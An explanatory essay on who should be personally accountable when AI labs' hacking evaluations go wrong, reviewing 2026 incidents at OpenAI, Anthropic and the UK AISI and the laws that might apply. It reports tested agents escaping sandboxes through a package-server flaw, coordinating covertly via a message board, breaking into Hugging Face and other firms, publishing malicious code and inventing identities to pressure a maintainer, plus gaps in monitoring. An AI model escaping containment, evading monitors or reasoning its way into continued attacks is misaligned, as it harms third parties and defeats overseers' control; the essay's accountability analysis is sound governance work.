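# Who should personally answer when an AI lab's test goes wrong? Individual accountability for incidents during evaluation

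## What went wrong in the 2026 AI tests, and who made the decisions?

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release. In some tests, they ask a model to do something dangerous, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software and breaking in through it. In 2026, several of these tests went wrong. Models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers of ChatGPT and Claude, reached the open internet and broke into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies published long accounts of what the models did and which technical defences failed, but neither named anyone who made any of the decisions involved.

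AI governance has no settled answer on whether someone should be personally accountable for such an event, or who that should be. Banking, clinical trials and biosafety each assign certain duties to a named individual before anything goes wrong, and AI testing could in principle borrow from any of them. A sensible answer depends on what kind of failures these were. Working that out means examining them as a series of human choices, which is mostly not how the companies describe them.

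### The tests and the sandbox

An AI agent is a model that has tools (a command line, a web browser, somewhere to run code) and works towards a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. An agentic evaluation tests a model working in this way. In the Anthropic cases, a single run took between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

The tests measured hacking skill. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a common format called the capture-the-flag exercise. The testers invent a scenario, hide a piece of secret text on another machine in a simulated network, and tell the model to break in and fetch it, without specifying how. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws.

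Labs run these tests with some of the usual safeguards off. The public version of a model comes with classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous requests, and a hacking test run with them on would largely measure the filters. Developers also want to know what a new model can do without protection so they can decide how much it needs. But this means the model is much less restrained during testing. After its incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the commercial product's instructions and surrounding software.

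So the safety of the exercise depends on the sandbox, the closed computer environment where the tested model is meant to stay. Anthropic said that running without safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." Some sandboxes have openings by design. OpenAI's sandbox blocked direct internet access but let agents fetch software packages from an internal server, because many tasks need them. The UK government's testing institute allowed internet access. An evaluation incident occurs when a model acts outside the limits its testers set, whether or not anyone outside the lab is harmed.

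### Responsibility, accountability, liability and blame

People often use responsibility, accountability, liability and blame interchangeably, but the rest of the argument depends on distinguishing them. Suppose a restaurant gives its customers food poisoning because a junior cook left the chicken out overnight. The cook had responsibility for the chicken, because putting it away was the cook's task. The head chef has accountability, because the chef runs the kitchen and must explain to the owner how the staff check the cold room and why the check failed that night. If the explanation is poor, the chef may lose a bonus or the job. The company that owns the restaurant has liability, because it faces a fine and claims for damages. Blame is the judgement that somebody did wrong and deserves reproach, and it tends to fall on the cook, who was most directly involved.

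If the cold-room alarm had also been broken for a month, and the chef had twice asked the owner to pay for a repair, the owner would have something to explain too. The cook still had the task, but blaming the cook alone would start to look like a mistake.

Individual accountability is a named person's duty to explain and justify how they or their staff did a task, with consequences for that person if it was done badly. It doesn't require a lawsuit, and the person need not have done the task themselves. The 2026 accounts describe plenty of responsibility, in the sense above, among teams, responders and partners, but almost no accountability.

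### OpenAI, May to July 2026

In late August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on its incident. Most of what the public knows about decisions inside the company comes from this report, which is the company's own account. It names no individuals, possibly for legal reasons, since outside lawyers worked with the company on the response it describes.

The problems began in training, some weeks before the test that made the news. In May, agents whose tasks depended on files they could not reach started leaving notes for one another on the internal package server. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in that server to get onto the internet. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the server as a message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team, and its chronology contains no sign that the team passed on what it saw.

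A month later the behaviour appeared in an ExploitGym evaluation. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the package server. The next day a security monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside the research network. Responders correctly traced the activity to the evaluation and recognised that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way to move around the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

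The agents controlled the server for another week, until the volume of their activity caused an outage late on 4 July. On 5 July responders opened a security incident and found an administrator-level compromise. They took the server offline, and over two days OpenAI revoked the login that many workloads shared, blocked the weaknesses it knew of and reported the flaw to the server software's developer. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

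OpenAI admits that during those two days, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed or understand what it meant that agents were communicating. Colleagues could have corrected them, since responders had described the message board on 27 June and another team had seen one in May. The leaders treated the incident as only a server compromise and had the server rebuilt, and the tests started again.

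Within about a day of the restart, agents were back on the internet by a different route. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, took credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 700 agents took part. The three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises for the research groups METR and Redwood Research, and their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation process.

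When Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, OpenAI had not noticed its own involvement. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether its data was affected. The alert that finally led OpenAI to the connection came on 19 July, from separate activity in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. While following it up on 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the material the agents had stored, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

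According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." Both accounts fairly describe the same events, and the obvious candidate for blame is whoever was on call on 27 June.

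Blaming the on-call staff would probably be unjust, or at least far too narrow. Suspicious network activity is not obviously alarming during a test of hacking skill, since the test is meant to elicit attempts to break into things. OpenAI also says the staff "advised", which implies that somebody else could have decided otherwise, but it does not identify that person. If nobody clearly held the power to stop a run, the on-call staff made the decision by default, without the full history they should have had. OpenAI now promises to clarify who may pause activity and who approves restarting it, which suggests that this was unclear in June.

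Several choices made well before then also shaped the outcome. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's evaluations, and the benchmark's creators have said that some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Somebody at OpenAI left them in, possibly without knowing how many there were. Somebody also allowed certain agents far more reasoning than the company's products offer, and OpenAI found that the longer a model could work, the more likely it was to probe the sandbox and join in. The model behind most of the intrusion was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents.

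OpenAI also chose what to monitor. It already had a system for reading the reasoning that models write out as they work, but used it mainly on internal coding agents and much less on research workloads. OpenAI estimates that the version it now runs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate should be treated with some caution because it was made afterwards by people who knew what to look for. Even so, it suggests that much of the explanation lies with whoever set the monitoring priorities rather than with the on-call staff.

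### The warnings to OpenAI's executives

Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a September New York Times article, describes emails that the technical report does not mention. Two employees wrote to top executives months before the incident because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees, who spoke anonymously, told the Times that the company added no security measures as a result.

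Reporters saw the messages, so the exchange is fairly solid evidence, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on the employees' word. The connection to July is only suggestive, because the emails concerned monitoring in general and didn't predict that agents would coordinate through a package server. Still, OpenAI later conceded that its monitoring of tests was weak. If the report is accurate, this case resembles the restaurant with the broken alarm, because people with the power to pay for better monitoring heard about the problem, weighed it against a deadline and put the deadline first.

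The article also comes closest to naming who made the decisions. According to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese-language summary, employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, make many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, is not deeply involved. This describes who usually decides, but it does not establish who answered the two employees' emails, let alone who approved the restart on 7 July. 杨 (2026) reports in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* that OpenAI replied that it takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, added that OpenAI had slowed some of its development work and needed to improve faster.

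### Anthropic and Irregular

Anthropic received no alert that anyone could have dismissed, and it began looking for incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July. On 23 July it started reviewing old test transcripts, found signs of internet access and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, the earliest from April. On 27 July it sent notices to its testing partner and to the three organisations whose systems its models had entered. It reached two of those organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic published its account on 30 July.

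All three incidents happened in environments built by Irregular, an outside evaluator (a company or public body that builds or runs tests of a lab's models). Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic attributes this to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and says that neither company knew about the open connection.

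In the most serious case, a model targeted a real company in four runs of the same exercise because the company's name matched that of the fictional target. The model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, a model published harmful code on a public software registry. The code stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped once it concluded in its reasoning that the target was real.

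Anthropic does not explain the misunderstanding. Irregular may have thought that Anthropic wanted the connection, or each firm may have assumed that the other had checked. Anyone trying to assign accountability would need to know what happened. The omission fits the company's stated method. Citing "a blameless postmortem culture", Anthropic said that it would approach the repairs as though it alone were responsible. A blameless review looks for causes in the system and assigns no personal fault, on the reasoning that people will then talk more freely. However, outsiders cannot tell whether a particular person had the job of checking the connection and skipped it, or whether no one had that job. Anthropic did acknowledge that the two firms could have tested every internet path beforehand, watched the logs during the runs, or read the transcripts more closely afterwards.

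Anthropic's first account was incomplete. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to examine, staff found more runs with internet access that the original search had missed. In one of them, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into someone's systems in January 2026. This fourth incident was now the earliest known, and it had gone undetected for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, used its own model to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

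Anthropic also changed its diagnosis. On 30 July it had judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Its instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation, and in their written reasoning they mostly treated the real targets as simulated. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in a later assessment and now finds two kinds of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence to justify carrying on. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when that could do harm.

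Part of the evidence came from an experiment on the run in which Claude Mythos 5 had published the harmful code. Researchers restarted the model from points in the middle of the transcript and edited what it saw so that the environment looked less like a simulation. The model acknowledged possible real-world harm more often but kept taking offensive actions. It stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that the environment was real. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

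The new diagnosis does little to excuse the people involved. A test lead (the person who designs and runs a particular evaluation) may seem less at fault for an open connection if the model disregarded plain signs that it was attacking a real company, but Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened in environments sealed off as intended. The diagnosis also makes decisions about how to train a model and how to audit it before release relevant, so if anything, more people now have decisions to explain. The company says that its audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe, although it had described milder forms of both behaviours in documents published with earlier models.

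Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, so it published one week after starting its search. Its first explanation, since revised, was wrong on a central point. Anyone who imposed personal penalties on 30 July would have relied on a mistaken account of the cause and an incomplete count of the incidents.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers one cyber challenge that its staff ran 122 times across seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations; 17 came from Claude Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure a human maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting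 harm.

AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, so no sandbox failed in the ordinary sense. It wanted the agents to be able to download tools and the test to resemble the conditions of a human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers. AISI had considered the risk acceptable for earlier models, and it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." This describes a human decision as clearly as anything in these documents, though AISI does not say whose decision it was. The timing is awkward, because the agents' actions ran from 25 to 28 July and OpenAI had gone public on 21 July. Four days is not long to rethink a testing programme, but Anthropic had halted its own tests within two days of OpenAI's announcement.

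AISI's response to the alert went much better. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had also traced an alert to a test, but they let the test continue. The British team had an easier decision, since it could see an agent interfering with a real public project, but somebody there evidently had the authority to stop everything at once.

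Constantin (2026) reported in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that OpenAI disclosed two further incidents on the day AISI published, including a break-in at a real website. According to 凤凰网's summary, The Times also lists Google and Meta among the companies that have disclosed escapes from test environments.

### Who took each decision

Every evaluation involves much the same decisions, from designing the task to disclosing an incident. The organisations' own accounts identify decision-makers only by company, team or shift, if at all. OpenAI mentions an internal Safety Advisory Group and a board-level Safety and Security Committee, but describes their role as general oversight and review of the repairs, and does not describe either as having a role in starting or restarting these tests. The record has the least detail on restarts, which is unfortunate because OpenAI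 restarted testing on 7 July, four days before the breach.

| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of the test | OpenAI used the ExploitGym tasks and set the reasoning allowances; no individual named | Irregular built the environments and Anthropic wrote the instructions; no individual named | AISI designed the test; no individual named |
| Removal of safeguards | Company practice for tests of maximum capability; approver unknown | Standard practice for cyber evaluations; approver unknown | AISI had the developers' classifiers off, as a trusted tester; approver unknown |
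| Containment check | OpenAI relied on its research network controls; owner of the check unknown | Neither firm caught the open connection; unclear which had the duty to check | AISI chose open internet access and did not revisit the risk in time; decision-maker unknown |
| Monitoring | OpenAI aimed its reasoning monitors mainly at coding agents; the Times reports that unnamed executives put speed first when employees raised monitoring | Neither firm caught the problem while the tests were running; owner unknown | General security monitoring only, with none built for the test; owner unknown |
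| Response to an alert | On-call staff advised against a stop on 27 June; responders took the server offline on 5 July and OpenAI stopped the tests after the alert of 19 July | No alert; Anthropic began its own review and halted cyber tests on 23 July | The security and evaluation teams ended all runs within an hour on 28 July |
| Restart | Tests resumed on 7 July; approver unknown | Anthropic's July account names no approver | AISI's account names no approver |
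| Disclosure | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July; executives received regular reports, approver unknown | Anthropic sent private notices on 27 July and published on 30 July; approver unknown | AISI told GitHub, the site its agents had misused, then published on 4 August; approver unknown |

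## Who is legally answerable for such an incident today?

If anyone is legally answerable today, it is mostly the company. Nearly every rule written for AI developers so far places its duties and fines on the company, and the investigations and lawsuits that followed the 2026 incidents also target companies. Even the case against the companies is weaker than the events might suggest, because legislators thought more about released products than about tests. People inside a lab could in principle be liable under older, more general law, such as negligence, but a claimant or prosecutor would struggle to win such a case.

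### The EU AI Act and its exemption for testing

The EU's AI Act carries the largest fines of any AI law discussed here. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to assess and reduce the risks the models pose. The European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The lab is fined as the model's provider, and the Act sets no matching fine for the lab's managers or staff.

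*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they volunteered insufficient. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first such requests to 24 August, so the October reports may describe a process already some weeks old. According to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission is now preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission officially confirms only that it is assessing the replies.

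Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays both sides from a Euronews article. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity." An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

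Both readings have drawbacks. On Scannell's reading, a lab could do serious damage with an unreleased model and owe nothing under the EU's main AI law. The Commission's reading makes the outcome depend on where the agents happened to go, even though the careless decision, such as using a leaky sandbox or leaving a log unwatched, is the same whether or not the company they break into has European customers. The Commission has asked whether the breaches hit organisations based in the EU, so Anthropic's exposure may depend on who its models' victims were.

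The exemption may also not cover everything OpenAI did, because it is for work on models that are not yet on the market. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models that carried out the attack, alongside a "pre-release model." If Sol was already on sale in Europe by then, OpenAI would find it harder to describe the whole exercise as testing before release.

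The Act leaves companies to decide who does the required work. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, is more specific. Its chapter on safety and security commits a company to defining who is responsible for severe risks at each level of the organization. A board committee might oversee the risks, while executives are responsible for managing them and delegate parts of that work to people such as the head of research. Other staff monitor how the company manages the risks, and an internal auditor or someone similar checks the overall process.

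This is probably the closest that current AI rules come to setting out who is accountable, but it covers only broad risks and carries no personal penalties. A company could probably follow it faithfully and still have nobody clearly in charge of restarting a particular test.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from using models internally and the governance practices that ensure the company follows its own processes. The law does not require the company to name a responsible person. Only the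 state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which fall on the company and are capped at $1 million per violation.

SB 53 may still apply indirectly to a badly run test, because a large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. If a company commits in its framework to having a particular officer approve every restart, skipping that approval could cost it up to $1 million, a risk it avoids if the framework never mentions restarts. A cautious legal department therefore has a reason to keep the framework vague, although the law requires it to address certain topics.

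New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, does not take effect until 1 January 2027, although the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). It follows SB 53 closely, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must also file a statement of their ownership and contact details with the state's financial regulator. This gives investigators someone to contact, but it does not make that person answerable for a test.

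An earlier draft of RAISE, published by the New York State Senate, went further and would have required each large developer to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance." An outside auditor would have checked every year whether the company had designated these people and given them enough power. Penalties would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. In the replacement text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the list of what a framework must contain omits the designation requirement and includes only a general duty to institute governance practices.

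### Whether a test can produce a reportable incident

A duty to report incidents does little for accountability if it doesn't cover the events of July. Differences in how a reportable incident is defined therefore matter more than the deadlines, which are 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if someone is in imminent danger. The table includes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced on 23 July, as described in *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

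| Rule | What a developer must report | Treatment of tests |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by tampering with or theft of its weights; harm from a catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage); a model's deception of its developer that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Leaves out deception in a test designed to elicit it; no other exclusion |
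| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same events as SB 53 | The same as SB 53 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | At least ten deaths; damage of $100 million; a model sabotaging an order to shut down; a model concealing from monitors what it can do or has done; loss of control over a model | Leaves out everything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing" |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Serious incidents, such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model | Depends on how far the AI Act's exemption extends |

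The break-in at Hugging Face fell outside SB 53 mainly because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies to only one of the four categories of incident, and only when the test was designed to make a model deceive its developer. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. If an escaped agent had shut down a hospital's computers and a patient had died, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report it, even though it happened during a test.

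Only the deception category might have covered what happened. Some of the troubling behaviour began in training in May, outside any evaluation, so the exclusion might not have applied to it. But the state would have to show that the agents used deceptive techniques to get round OpenAI's controls or monitoring, and that this demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Leaving notes on an internal server is not obviously deceptive, even if nobody at the company intended the agents to do it.

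The AI Kill Switch Act has lower thresholds, but its exclusion is much broader. Lawmakers cited the Hugging Face break-in when they introduced it, yet the bill would not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. The timing may explain this, since the draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI identified its models as the intruders. Lawmakers also had a decent reason to leave out tests, because labs deliberately provoke bad behaviour thousands of times and reporting all of it would overwhelm a regulator. But that reason only covers what a model does inside the sandbox, and it seems a poor one for exempting an attack on somebody else's servers.

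The earlier RAISE draft made no exception for tests and would probably have applied to the July events. It covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, provided that the incident gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm.

### The American cases so far

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has taken the strongest action against a lab. His office announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes claims of unfair competition and public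 nuisance, which come from general law rather than law specific to AI. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and notified the affected organisations, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found.

The state wants a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, which is negligible for a company of OpenAI's size. Courts can count violations in other ways. The state also wants an order changing OpenAI's practices and repayment of money that people and organisations lost, which would probably matter more. Bot Mutiny notes that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection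 agency, has separately demanded documents on safety incidents from both labs.

Reports of the cases over testing describe companies as the defendants and mention no executive or employee. The coverage also mentions no prosecution of anyone at either lab. Two other lawsuits do name Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but both predate the July break-in. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, announces a lawsuit accusing him and the company of concealing the dangers of ChatGPT from consumers. Edelson PC's complaint in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) lists him as an individual defendant. Claimants are therefore willing to sue an individual, but they chose a well-known chief executive, and an outsider would find it much harder to learn the name of a test lead.

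### Why computer-crime law fits badly

Breaking into someone's servers is a crime, but nobody faces a charge over the Hugging Face intrusion. A charge would be difficult because hacking offences depend on what a person intended or knew. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes someone who intentionally gets into a computer without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires that the person intended to gain access and knew they had no permission. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the intrusion deliberately, it would likely be a criminal violation of the American statute. As far as anyone has shown, no human at OpenAI chose the target or knew at the time that agents were attacking it.

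Whoever approved the restart on 7 July presumably knew that agents had taken over an internal server a few days earlier, and perhaps should have guessed that they might get out again. Knowingly running a risk without a good reason is recklessness. That is a serious fault, but a prosecutor would need to prove that the person intended to enter Hugging Face's systems.

A civil case is now testing the limits of this obstacle. On 29 September the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued two OpenAI entities under California's hacking law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes one to be accessed. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST also relies on a new section of the state's civil code, which bars defendants who developed or used an AI from arguing in their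 defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm." OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

The new section removes an excuse, but LASST must still prove knowledge. It alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. A court might accept that as knowledge of the break-in, or it might decide that general awareness of misbehaving agents is too vague. The section also concerns AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, but the servers the agents entered belonged to another organisation, not LASST.

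Knowledge is even harder to prove against an individual, because it was spread across teams. One OpenAI team saw the message board in May, responders saw it again in June, and the leaders handling the July compromise knew about neither sighting. American courts have sometimes treated the combined knowledge of several employees as their employer's own, as a federal appeals court allowed a jury to do in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Not all courts accept this approach, and it works only against organisations, so an engineer can't be convicted based on what a colleague on another team noticed.

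In a few fields, American courts can convict managers without proof that they knew of the particular offence. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse because his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the problem. But that rule developed from food and drug law, and no comparable offence exists for AI testing.

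### Negligence and the duties of directors

Negligence requires no intent. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have in that position, and caused a loss that the law compensates. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* offers a stricter principle: "Whoever removes known safety measures owns what happens next." Under ordinary negligence, removing the safeguards wouldn't be enough to establish liability, since labs do it routinely. A court would look at whether the people running the test made up for it with adequate containment and monitoring.

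A test lead could be negligent in this sense, and so could an executive who refused to fund monitoring. Claimants would still usually sue the company, because an employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work and has far more money to pay damages. Hugging Face, the most likely claimant, also showed little interest in suing, at least in July, when its chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation. Negligence law therefore gives a lab a financial reason to take care, but it rarely requires a named person to explain a decision.

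Company law comes closer to making individuals answerable. OpenAI's main entities are incorporated in Delaware, where directors have a duty of oversight, known as the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case. They can be personally liable if they make no real attempt to set up a system for learning about serious legal risks, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. A Delaware court held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that senior officers owe the same duty within their own areas, so a chief information security officer might have to answer for ignoring security warnings.

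OpenAI employees reportedly emailed top executives about weak monitoring, and a claimant would look for warnings like these. The claim would still be difficult, because the claimant must prove bad faith, and executives who read a warning and decided that speed mattered more may only have made a poor business judgement. Delaware courts have also been more willing to apply the duty to breaches of law than to ordinary business risks. Since so little law governs AI testing, there are fewer breaches that directors could be liable for overlooking. The claim also normally belongs to the company, with shareholders suing on its behalf, so a victim such as Hugging Face could not bring it.

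### Managers' liability in EU cybersecurity law and in China

Some other areas of technology law hold individuals responsible more directly. The EU's NIS2 directive, which sets cybersecurity duties for organisations in important sectors, requires their management bodies to approve security measures and oversee how staff carry them out. Member states must make it possible to hold those bodies liable for breaches of these duties. For the most essential organisations, authorities can also seek to bar a chief executive temporarily from managerial functions if earlier enforcement has failed.

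NIS2 does not list AI model development among its sectors, though a lab that also provides a listed service, such as cloud computing, may fall within the directive. Its duty would then be to secure its own networks and services. A shared server that test agents can take over is plausibly a failure of that duty, but it is harder to say the same of the decision to give a model a dangerous task.

In China, liability extends further down the company hierarchy. Under the Cybersecurity Law, authorities can fine the company and, separately, the manager directly in charge and other directly responsible staff. Amendments in force since January 2026 raised the maximum fine for an individual to 1 million yuan, roughly $140,000, in the most serious cases. The Personal Information Protection Law also allows regulators to bar responsible people from senior posts for a time after a serious violation. Neither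 law was written for AI tests, but both could apply if an escaped agent exposed a network or personal data.

Under the Chinese approach, investigators usually identify the responsible person after the incident. In a case like OpenAI's, an investigator working backwards from the damage might well stop at the on-call staff and never reach whoever set the monitoring priorities.

### What Congress asked Anthropic

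Members of the US Congress have tried to get explanations without waiting for a court. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, led a letter to Anthropic on 10 August asking about its incidents. Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" and said it did not fully answer most of the questions.

Casar complained that Anthropic had not released its logs. It had also not told him how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised container, or whether the company had disclosed those events to anyone. He still wanted to know whether anybody had warned Anthropic beforehand, and what its rules were for escalating incidents to leadership. He also asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents it had disclosed were the only ones. Anthropic has acknowledged a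 fourth.

Some of Casar's demands were less reasonable. Casar asked for a commitment to guardrails that would guarantee no recurrence, which no lab could honestly give, and publishing raw logs might expose details of the organisations that the models had broken into. But Casar also addressed individual accountability directly, asking whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had collected network logs from the test environments, and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them?"

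He asked for full answers by 15 September, but a letter from a member of Congress is only a request. Anthropic would face no legal penalty for ignoring it unless a committee issued a subpoena.

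## How does the UK senior managers regime make named people answer for a firm's failures?

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime requires banks to give their regulators a document listing what each senior manager is responsible for, including technology. A regulator could usually use it to find at least the senior manager in charge of reviewing a bank's network logs. If the bank breaks a rule because nobody read the logs, the regulators may be able to fine that manager personally. The regime began with banks in March 2016, covered insurers fully by December 2018 and reached most other financial firms a year later.

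Two regulators run the senior managers regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial safety of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets.

### Why Parliament created the regime

British taxpayers rescued several banks in the 2008 financial crisis, but regulators punished very few of the people who had run them. At HBOS, which nearly collapsed, the regulator of the time fined only one senior executive and did not fine the chairman or chief executives. Peter Cummings, who had led the bank's corporate lending, paid £500,000 in 2012.

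Regulators could already fine individuals, but they had to prove personal misconduct, which was difficult when nobody had written down who was responsible for what. In an important 2012 case, a tribunal cancelled a £100,000 fine that the regulator had imposed on John Pottage, who ran UBS's wealth management business in Britain, over weak controls there. Pottage had found problems and started to fix them, and the dispute was about whether he should have ordered a wider overhaul sooner. The tribunal decided that the regulator had not shown that he acted unreasonably.

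In 2013, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards complained that senior bankers had avoided accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making" (quoted in the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*, 2020). The commission wanted each important responsibility to belong to somebody, because "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere." Boards would remain, and managers could still delegate.

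### How a firm puts names to responsibilities

Senior managers need approval from one or both regulators before they start the job. They include executives, such as the chief executive and the heads of finance and operations, and some non-executives, such as the chair of the risk committee. The firm first checks that the candidate is fit and proper, meaning honest, competent and financially sound, and then applies for approval. The regulators interview about 5% of candidates. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146, while firms withdrew 98. The PRA had never formally rejected anyone, but firms probably withdrew some of those 98 applications because they expected a rejection.

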